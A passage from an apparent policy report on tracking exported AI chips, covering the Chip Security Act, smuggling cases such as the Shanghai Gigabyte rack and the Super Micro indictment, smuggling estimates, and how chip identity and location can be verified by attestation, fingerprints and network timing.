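An office of that size can read a monthly report with one line per product. To check eight hundred serial numbers per shipment, it would need a database that flags duplicates and gaps, and staff with time to investigate them. The database would probably cost less than the staff. Fist and Grunewald proposed a pilot registry and estimated its cost, which comes to about half a percent of the BIS budget. A full registry would cost more, especially if officials followed up every mismatch.

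### The Chip Security Act

A bill close to passing in Congress would let the Commerce Department keep a list of exported chips. Its House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, told reporters that any chip leaving the country should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised draft bill from July 2025, would cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them, using the same classifications as the export rules. The Secretary of Commerce could narrow this to products marketed for AI data centres, which would exclude gaming cards powerful enough to qualify.

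Before anyone exported a covered product, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country, the product would need a "chip security mechanism" that verifies its location. The draft gives several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that all its chips are accounted for, if the Secretary is satisfied that it keeps secure and continuous control of them
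- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server at a known place
- other methods that the Secretary decides can establish location with "significant confidence".

These options would produce very different evidence. An auditor can count the chips in a building and compare them with a list of serial numbers. A timed signal gives only an approximate location. A certification is a statement by the company that has the chips, so an American cloud company could satisfy the rule with little outside checking.

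The bill would also create a duty to report diversion. Anyone with a licence or other export authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a product was not at the location on their application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. This clause would not require sellers to look for such information.

A short clause on enforcement most resembles a registry. It would allow the Secretary to verify who owns exported chips and where they are, to "maintain a record" of each product's location and current end user, and to require licence holders to supply the information. Because the clause uses the word "may", the Secretary could decline to build a registry.

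Chipmakers had worried about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside an approved area. The draft states that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require either, or to make location hardware mandatory. This provision is weaker than a ban because it guides how courts and officials read the bill but does not remove any power the Commerce Department has under other laws.

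#### How the text changed

The introduced bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification, and the July 2025 draft extended this to a year. The introduced bill also required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms. The draft changed this wording to "secured by" and added a list of options, including audits and certification, so a chip would no longer need a special feature of its own.

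The introduced version also had a second stage, in which the Commerce Department would study stronger mechanisms and then require those it considered appropriate. The draft puts more emphasis on incentives, such as faster licensing for products that use the stronger mechanisms. It also appears to drop from the study ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

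The draft added a waiver for cases where foreign chips without any such mechanism undermine the bill's goals. The Secretary would first have to try extending US jurisdiction over those chips through a Foreign Direct Product Rule. If that proved insufficient, the Secretary could waive any of the bill's requirements after giving Congress at least seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

Most of these changes favour chipmakers, but adding audits could also help a registry. An auditor has to know which chips should be at a site, so somebody has to keep a list of them.

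#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, with support that Mondaq describes as overwhelming. The approved text may differ from the July 2025 draft in details such as deadlines. Supporters then worked to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for the last half century.

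By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, along with two other measures on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve including the three measures in the final defence bill, people familiar with the matter told Eastland. They added that the measures had changed little. The year before, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that got a different chip measure removed from the defence bill. The new measures have already passed the stage at which such efforts usually happen.

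As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not law. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. Eastland writes that the act would require chips sent abroad to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the bill still allows the broader choice of methods. If the president signed it in late December, a 180-day deadline would fall in June 2027 and a one-year deadline in December 2027.

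#### What it would add to the records

If the Commerce Department used its new power, it could record the current user and location of each licensed chip abroad. Today it mostly has records of quantities and first buyers. With inventories and location checks, officials could also find records that are no longer correct, which they can't do with customs filings.

The list would still leave out many chips, including those that stay in the United States. The location requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a product, so chips already abroad could remain outside the system until they were next exported or transferred. The July 2025 draft also requires people with a licence or other authorisation to supply the information. A chip sold without a licence to a German company might therefore have a working location check but no entry in the record.

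The draft also would not require later owners to report unless they needed an authorisation of their own, even though they would know the most about where a chip went. It has no rule on reporting scrapped chips either. Because the record would not include scrapped chips, the domestic stock or an opening count, officials could not use it to calculate the current stock of chips.

### What other governments require

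Taiwan, Singapore and the European Union all require permits to export some goods with both civilian and military uses. Like American licences, these permits generally cover a particular transaction at the border. Companies can move most such goods between EU member states without a permit, so a data-centre operator could send servers from Ireland to Poland without applying to either government. The Chinese government issues end-user certificates for some imported computers, and American exporters have to give BIS the numbers of some of these certificates.

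In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips, so that servers reached the right data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, but officials cannot use these permits to determine which chips have come into the country.

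On 1 December 2026, the day the first American monthly reports fell due, a later Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The monthly reports and licence applications should soon give BIS many of those names for new lawful shipments, but not for chips that arrived before the November rule. Malaysia would get the names only if BIS agreed to share them.

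Malaysian officials want the names so they can create entries in a public registry and check whether anyone later ships the equipment elsewhere. They have a strong reason to try, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

The minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia does this, it will collect information from chip owners, whereas the American reports come from exporters. The power figures could provide a rough check on the declared imports. A site that declared 8,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 3,000 might have left some chips idle or sold them.

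## How have controlled chips escaped the records?

The best-documented escape so far involves a single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Bloomberg reporters found mentioned in a Shanghai company's loan papers in November 2026. A bank, a warranty database, a manufacturer and a Malaysian customer each held part of the rack's history, but apparently nobody had put the parts together before.

### The rack in Shanghai

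The company, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered the rack as collateral, as Stan reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). The filings gave the rack's serial number and placed it at a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. They are good evidence that Shuoyao told its lender it held this particular rack, but they don't confirm its presence as an inspection would, and they don't explain how it had reached China.

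The number matched a Gigabyte rack in the warranty database, so Shuoyao had not invented it. Someone could still have copied it onto another machine, although a bank lending that much had good reason to inspect its collateral.

Gigabyte at first would not discuss the buyer. Three days after the story appeared, spokesperson Vincent Liu told a press conference that the company had matched the serial numbers to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack was a sample unit. Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit it needed and had signed an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations.

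Gigabyte's files therefore identify the first buyer, but outsiders have only Gigabyte's word for this because it has not named the customer. The files do not record what happened to the rack next. The company said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, and it believed it had later made more small shipments to the same customer. Neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that safeguards of this kind rely largely on paperwork, and that serial numbers often help only after the fact.

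Gigabyte has asked the Malaysian customer, which presumably knows more, to explain. According to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*, Liu said the customer was not one of the seven companies Washington had blacklisted the week before, including the cloud company Megaspeed. Newsbricks is a minor site, and The Straits Times reports only that Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

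Malaysian officials might also have a record, because their permit rule was already in effect when Gigabyte shipped the rack and an honest re-exporter would have applied for a permit. But The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, so the rule may be hard to enforce.

### Why the bank's record was true

The export paperwork may have been accurate when Gigabyte wrote it, but it went out of date when the rack was moved. Whoever moved the rack had a strong incentive not to report it.

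Both the lender and the borrower had reason to get the entry in the loan filing right. A lender needs to know which machine it can seize if the borrower stops paying, and a serial number makes it harder for the borrower to pledge the same machine to two banks. A borrower who made up a number could lose the loan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. Shuoyao therefore had little reason to hide the rack from a Chinese bank.

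China's central bank runs a credit registry that covers equipment used to secure loans and leases. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports that Reuters examined dozens of registry filings by companies with ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, and found up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million. Much of the equipment was at the same Shanghai site.

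Some of these entries come close to what a chip registry would contain. One deal covered 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips, and the records listed the servers' location and a value of up to $450,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms financed $270 million in AI servers*.

Even so, the records do not show whether the servers contained chips the United States bars from China, or when they arrived. The 128 servers had a total speed of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), or about 0.97 petaflops per chip. That is close to the rated speeds of both Nvidia's H100, a restricted chip, and the H800, which was once legal to import.

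A registry of collateral also misses anything a company bought with cash. Some borrowers give less detail than Shuoyao did. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200 chips but no serial numbers, which makes them harder to trace, The Straits Times notes. Borrowers who read the November coverage may also leave out serial numbers, if their lenders let them.

### The Super Micro case

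Nobody has yet shown whether anyone made a false statement about the Shanghai rack, or who did. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have detailed the statements they believe were false.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people who had worked for or with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The indictment identifies the buyer only as Company-1, a business in Southeast Asia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents presented it as their end user. Prosecutors say that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China, and that at least $510 million worth were sent there between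 late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants, both Super Micro managers, worked to get the holds lifted. One allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

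Prosecutors say the group also staged thousands of non-working replica servers for auditors to count, including some at a warehouse for a company audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. The local news outlet KEYT reported that during one audit, an auditor received photographs and videos of the replicas while off site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, surveillance cameras recorded two men allegedly putting serial-number labels on some of the same replicas.

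One of those men, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the case against either man, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the people involved deceived it.

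If the allegations are true, this is a harder case for a registry than the Shanghai rack, because a register built on sellers' reports would have listed Company-1 as the owner and shown nothing wrong. The false leases are more encouraging because they suggest that someone had asked whether Company-1 had room for its purchases. A registry office could ask every large buyer the same question.

### Megaspeed

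The evidence about Megaspeed is mostly a gap between the number of GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia catalogued. Alice Huang founded the company in Singapore in 2023 as a neocloud, a business that mainly rents out AI chips, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which is about 50,000 (37 percent) fewer than the company imported.

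The gap is a rough estimate based on import data and a manufacturer's count, and it could have innocent causes. Chips might have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia had not catalogued, or Megaspeed might have lawfully resold some. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The department did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

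BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS did not have to prove that Megaspeed had diverted anything. The Justice Department is running a separate criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

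BIS will now refuse applications for licences to supply Megaspeed by default. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will have little effect because it omits a footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS rejects this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing applies to named companies, so a new company with the same owners would not automatically be on it.

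Megaspeed has some connections with the site in Shanghai. Shuoyao, which pledged the Gigabyte rack, says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers. In 2024, Megaspeed also used a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project to describe its largest data centre to investors. But Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware there, according to The Straits Times.

Megaspeed's ownership is also an open question. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks through public records, found multiple ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed's original parent was 7Road, a Chinese games company. Sales of advanced chips to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent need a licence, so whether a sale to Megaspeed was legal could depend on who owned it that day. A registry would need to record the date of each change of parent company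 to show who that was.

### Shipments under their own names

In Southeast Asian trade data, C4ADS also identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one AI server. In Chinese government records, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These chips were part of much larger contracts.

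These numbers are almost no guide to the scale of smuggling. The $13.4 million is about half a percent of the sales in the Super Micro indictment. The analysts counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents, and checked six months of records for the Chinese purchases. They think the true volume is almost certainly larger. Trade data can't show whether a particular exporter had a licence, so the findings are strong leads, not proof of 50 crimes.

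Surprisingly, the chips appeared in the records. A customs database fails when a smuggler hides a shipment's contents, but these goods were identifiable from the documents, and a research group with no power to demand files picked them out.

A May 2025 shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai Kezhan had the customs description "storage chassis" but the product code for computing servers, and at $264,108 per unit the goods were too expensive to be chassis, The Straits Times reports. The price would fit servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. That doesn't prove what was in the boxes, but a simple program could have flagged the mismatch while the $11 million shipment was still at the airport.

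National totals can disagree in the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but it could have other causes. Customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by next destination, so Malaysian servers that went through Singapore could appear in China's total but not Malaysia's. The totals also include ordinary servers.

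### Which record failed?

The cases fall into four groups, depending on what went wrong with the record.

| Failure | Meaning | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False end user | The named buyer never intended to keep the chips | Company-1; a Malaysian shell company in a $120 million order | An indictment and one guilty plea; interviews with smugglers |
| Unrecorded onward transfer | The entry was true until the chips moved | Probably the Gigabyte rack; servers that data-centre operators resold | Records of both ends of the route but not the middle; resellers' own accounts |
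| False identity | A serial number was on the wrong machine | Replica servers in the Super Micro case; older machines shown to inspectors | An indictment and one guilty plea; resellers' own accounts |
| True record nobody compared | The information existed, but in separate files | Chinese loan filings; the C4ADS shipments; the "storage chassis" | Documents, though not always proof of a violation |

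A Chinese company bought about 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company in a $120 million order, according to The Information's interviews with smugglers, which CNAS summarises. The chips spent some weeks in a rented data centre before going to China. In a separate case, Singapore authorities arrested three people in January 2025 for misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers.

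The stories about older machines and resold servers come from Chinese resellers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in early 2025. They said data-centre operators and authorised Nvidia customers bought servers for their own use and resold some to China, according to Mint's *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia’s newest AI chips, defying US curbs*. Resellers know the trade but may exaggerate how easy it is, since they are also advertising.

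Some cases belong in more than one row. If the allegations are true, the Super Micro group used false identities to protect a false end user. The Gigabyte rack would move to the first row if the Malaysian customer had planned from the start to send it on. Megaspeed is not in the table because nobody has established that its chips went anywhere they shouldn't have.

The groups need different remedies. Officials need information that doesn't come from the buyer or seller, such as data on a building's electricity supply, to catch a false end user. A rule that owners must report transfers won't make a smuggler report one, but it gives inspectors a recorded number of machines to compare with their own count. A machine with a false identity can defeat that check unless inspectors can test whether the machine is genuine.

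Comparing accurate records with each other is probably the cheapest remedy, because somebody has already collected the data. But much of it belongs to other governments or to companies. BIS would have needed both Gigabyte's sales list and the Chinese filing to trace the Shanghai rack, and the filing was in a system that exists to protect Chinese lenders.

### How many chips have been smuggled?

In 2023 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would take more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. In 2025 they estimated that the number for 2024 was 140,000, more than ten times as high. Newer estimates extend to the end of 2025 and mostly use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

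| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Aqib Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled part of its calculation on CNAS's method. A mistake in the CNAS work could therefore affect all of them.

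CNAS multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. As a separate check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable, since some listings may be fake and large deals probably never appear online.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is very uncertain because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. It assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,800 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, so the model's range is narrower, but it is still wide.

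Epoch AI's other method starts from known cases and allows for those that nobody has detected:

total smuggled = known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose the known smuggling cases in which chips reached China add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 190,000 if investigators and journalists detect 80 percent of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI uses roughly this range of detection rates, with a median of 25 percent, although one of its footnotes puts the upper end at 60 percent. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

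The number of diverted chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of it. The Super Micro case has produced one guilty plea, and the Megaspeed case rests on a gap that the company has not accepted as evidence of diversion. A plea deal supports the claim that the chips in the Hao Global case reached China, but that case involves only 1,776 chips. Because the evidence for the larger cases is weaker, Epoch AI discounts them. For instance, it assumes that between half and all of Company-1's servers went to China.

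A charge of conspiracy doesn't establish that any chips arrived, either. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, for example, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. New cases also keep changing the total. In autumn 2026, months after Epoch AI published its estimate, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million in AI servers to China, according to Constantin.

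Epoch AI's final range may be too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either method alone (180,000 for known cases and 230,000 for vendors), because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two methods and the two draws are rarely both very low. But both methods rely partly on the same press reports, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

If the true number is at the low end of the range, 290,000, investigators or prosecutors already know about most of the smuggled chips, and enforcement is mainly a matter of acting on that information. If it is at the high end, 1.6 million, smuggling had supplied most of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, and most of the smugglers remain unknown.

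## How is an entry tied to a chip and a place?

Most records of AI chips identify each chip by a printed serial number. Anyone with a label printer can copy that number, as two men allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Recent chips allow a stronger check because each contains a secret key that it can use to prove its identity over a network. If a trusted server times the reply, officials can also work out the chip's maximum distance from the server.

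### Four ways to identify a chip

A customs officer can read a printed serial number while the chip is switched off, such as on a rack in a crate. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers may be able to forge the numbers on chips and racks. They suggest using printed numbers as a quick screen, then powering on the chip to confirm its identity cryptographically.

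Software can also read a GPU's identifier, so an operator can list thousands of chips without opening a server. But the list comes from the owner's own computers, so an owner who had secretly sold 150 chips could alter the software to keep reporting them.

A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. The maker puts a private key in the chip during manufacture and records the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature without learning the private one. A registry would store the public key next to the serial number, ideally from the packaging stage.

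Chips of the same model also differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfectly even. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a web page could tell GPUs of the same model apart by measuring small differences in speed among the processing units inside each one, a pattern engineers call a fingerprint.

| Identifier | Works with the power off? | What someone needs to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Yes | A label |
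| Number read by software | No | Control of the owner's computer |
| Cryptographic key | No | The private key from inside the chip |
| Manufacturing fingerprint | No | A fast, accurate simulation of the chip, or saved answers to every possible challenge |

### How attestation works

In attestation, a chip uses its key to show its identity and the state of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. Attestation typically has five steps.

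1. **Challenge.** A checking server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Signed measurement.** The chip computes a short summary of its firmware and settings, adds the random number, and signs the result with its private key.
3. **Certificate chain.** The server checks the signature using the chip's public key. It then checks the chip's certificate, a statement signed by the maker that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. There may be several certificates, each vouching for the one below, up to a maker's key that the server already trusts.
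4. **Comparison.** The server compares the measurement with reference values for approved firmware.
5. **Result.** The server records a pass if everything matches and a fail if anything does not.

The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer, and the certificates stop them from passing off a made-up key as one of Nvidia's.

In Nvidia's version, described in a technical post, a program on the customer's computer collects the signed measurement and sends it to an Nvidia service. The service compares it with reference values Nvidia generates when it builds each firmware version. Nvidia makes the chip, vouches for its key, supplies the reference values and decides whether the chip passes. The US government may be comfortable with that arrangement, but a rival government probably would not be.

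A pass means that a genuine chip with a particular key responded and was running approved firmware. An official still has to look up which registry entry has that key. The result doesn't show who owns the chip or whether it is in Singapore or Shanghai.

### Fingerprints as an alternative to keys

Attestation works only while the private key stays secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. An attacker might extract the key with a laser microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut into and alter circuits. Tee and Happel do not report anyone doing this to an AI chip. A smuggler who managed it could send the chip to China and use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer attestation requests with the stolen key.

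They propose checking the chip's fingerprint instead. Their program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Tiny physical differences affect which processor gets there first, so the order varies from chip to chip. The maker would record each chip's results before selling it, and a trusted server would later have the chip run the program again.

The server chooses a starting number, or seed, which changes which parts of the chip race and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. If the registry recorded only one result for each chip, a smuggler could save that answer, move the chip and send the saved answer every time.

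Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. The closest match in their records was the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better of two runs raised this to 100 percent. These are good results, but a registry might have to tell millions of chips apart. The test also did not establish whether fingerprints survive ageing, shipping or changes in temperature.

Timing is probably a bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the server would have to subtract that from the total delay to estimate the chip's distance. Light in an optical fibre needs about 38 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Shanghai and back, or 1.3 percent of the running time. A smuggler who made the program run 1.3 percent faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, could therefore hide a move between the two cities.

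Registration could also be slow. Suppose the maker wanted a fresh seed for every day of a chip's five-year life and recorded eight runs per seed, as Tee and Happel did. Each chip would have to run the program for almost 12 hours before it was sold. Checking weekly instead of daily would cut this to less than two hours.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) used a different fingerprint in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, based on how long each small processor in the GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern on one rented chip hardly changed during six hours at full load, which is some evidence of stability. The method also distinguished two chips perfectly, but they were different products, so the result does not show that it can tell apart two units of the same model, as a registry needs to do.

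The method looks more useful for checking a chip's model. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, shows no divisions in its memory. The newer B200 consists of two dies in one package, and a processor on one die takes about 30 clock cycles longer to reach memory on the other. An inspector could use such differences to catch an old chip carrying a new chip's label, which would help against the substitutions some resellers have described.

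### How a reply limits a chip's location

Satellite navigation is far more precise than network timing, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and one research team faked them with equipment costing about $200. An internet address is also easy to disguise. Brass and Aarne compared these options in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an April 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and concluded that timing a chip's replies was the most promising method. Computer scientists had already developed the technique to check where cloud companies kept their customers' data, and Brass and Aarne worked out how it could apply to exported chips.

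The method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 6 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,800 km there and back, and the chip is within 900 km of the landmark. If the signal travelled through optical fibre, where light covers about 200 km per millisecond, the limit is 600 km. The chip cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away, because a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds even in a vacuum.

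The chip could easily be in Malaysia, though, since Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore. The reply is good evidence against one kind of smuggling, but it would not confirm the address in a registry entry.

Ruling out the whole of China takes a faster reply than ruling out Shanghai. Hainan, the island province in the far south, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore would have to arrive within about 13 milliseconds. A landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds, because Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao.

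#### Why waiting does not help a smuggler much

Anyone who controls a chip's network connection can delay its replies. If the chip in Singapore took 30 milliseconds to reply instead of 6, the vacuum limit would grow from 900 km to 4,500 km, and the possible area would include Shanghai as well as Singapore. Added delay can only widen the area, so it can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be within 900 km of Singapore.

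A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. IAPS gives the example of data travelling 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, cities about 7,500 km apart. In the same report's figures, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Brass and Aarne suggest a strict time limit, after which officials would treat the chip's location as unproven.

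The assumed signal speed then determines how many honest owners fail. With a reply time of 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km at fibre speed and 4,500 km at vacuum speed. The chip in Singapore would pass a test to rule out Shanghai at fibre speed but fail it at vacuum speed. Brass and Aarne tried out real network timings and thought that honest chips might fail the vacuum test more than half the time. Fewer would fail the fibre test, but a smuggler with a good radio or satellite link could beat it.

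Some systems estimate the most likely location instead of setting a limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that uses each landmark's past timings to work out where a chip probably is. This can be more precise, but it makes cheating easier. In a 2010 study that Brass and Aarne cite, added delays moved an estimated location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

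A smuggler can also make replies faster than the system expects by using dark fibre, cable that its owner has installed but is not using, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that renting a strand from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. This could make a chip seem closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not if it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. The vacuum limit is cruder, but it is better evidence if a registry's findings might end up in court.

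#### What more landmarks add

One landmark puts the chip inside a circle. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 150 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Singapore.

Every extra millisecond the chip spends preparing a signature adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. A server can subtract the usual signing time, but only if the owner cannot speed up the signing.

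Landmarks can be most vulnerable to tampering where they are most useful. A landmark inside China would help locate chips there, but Chinese agents could gain control of it and make it report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

With a registry entry, officials only have to check whether a chip is close to its registered site, rather than work out its location from scratch. A smuggler might make a chip in Kaliningrad appear to be in Gdansk, about 100 km away, but would find it very hard to make one in South Africa appear to be in Canada. Smugglers would therefore have to find chips registered near the place where they wanted to use them.

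### How accurate is it in practice?

Accuracy depends mostly on the distance to the nearest landmark. In 2026 Alpay and Alpay took timings of several rented machines from public landmarks around the world, then tested whether those timings could rule out 11 false locations.

| Machine | Landmarks that contributed | Tightest limit on distance | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
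| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| A machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

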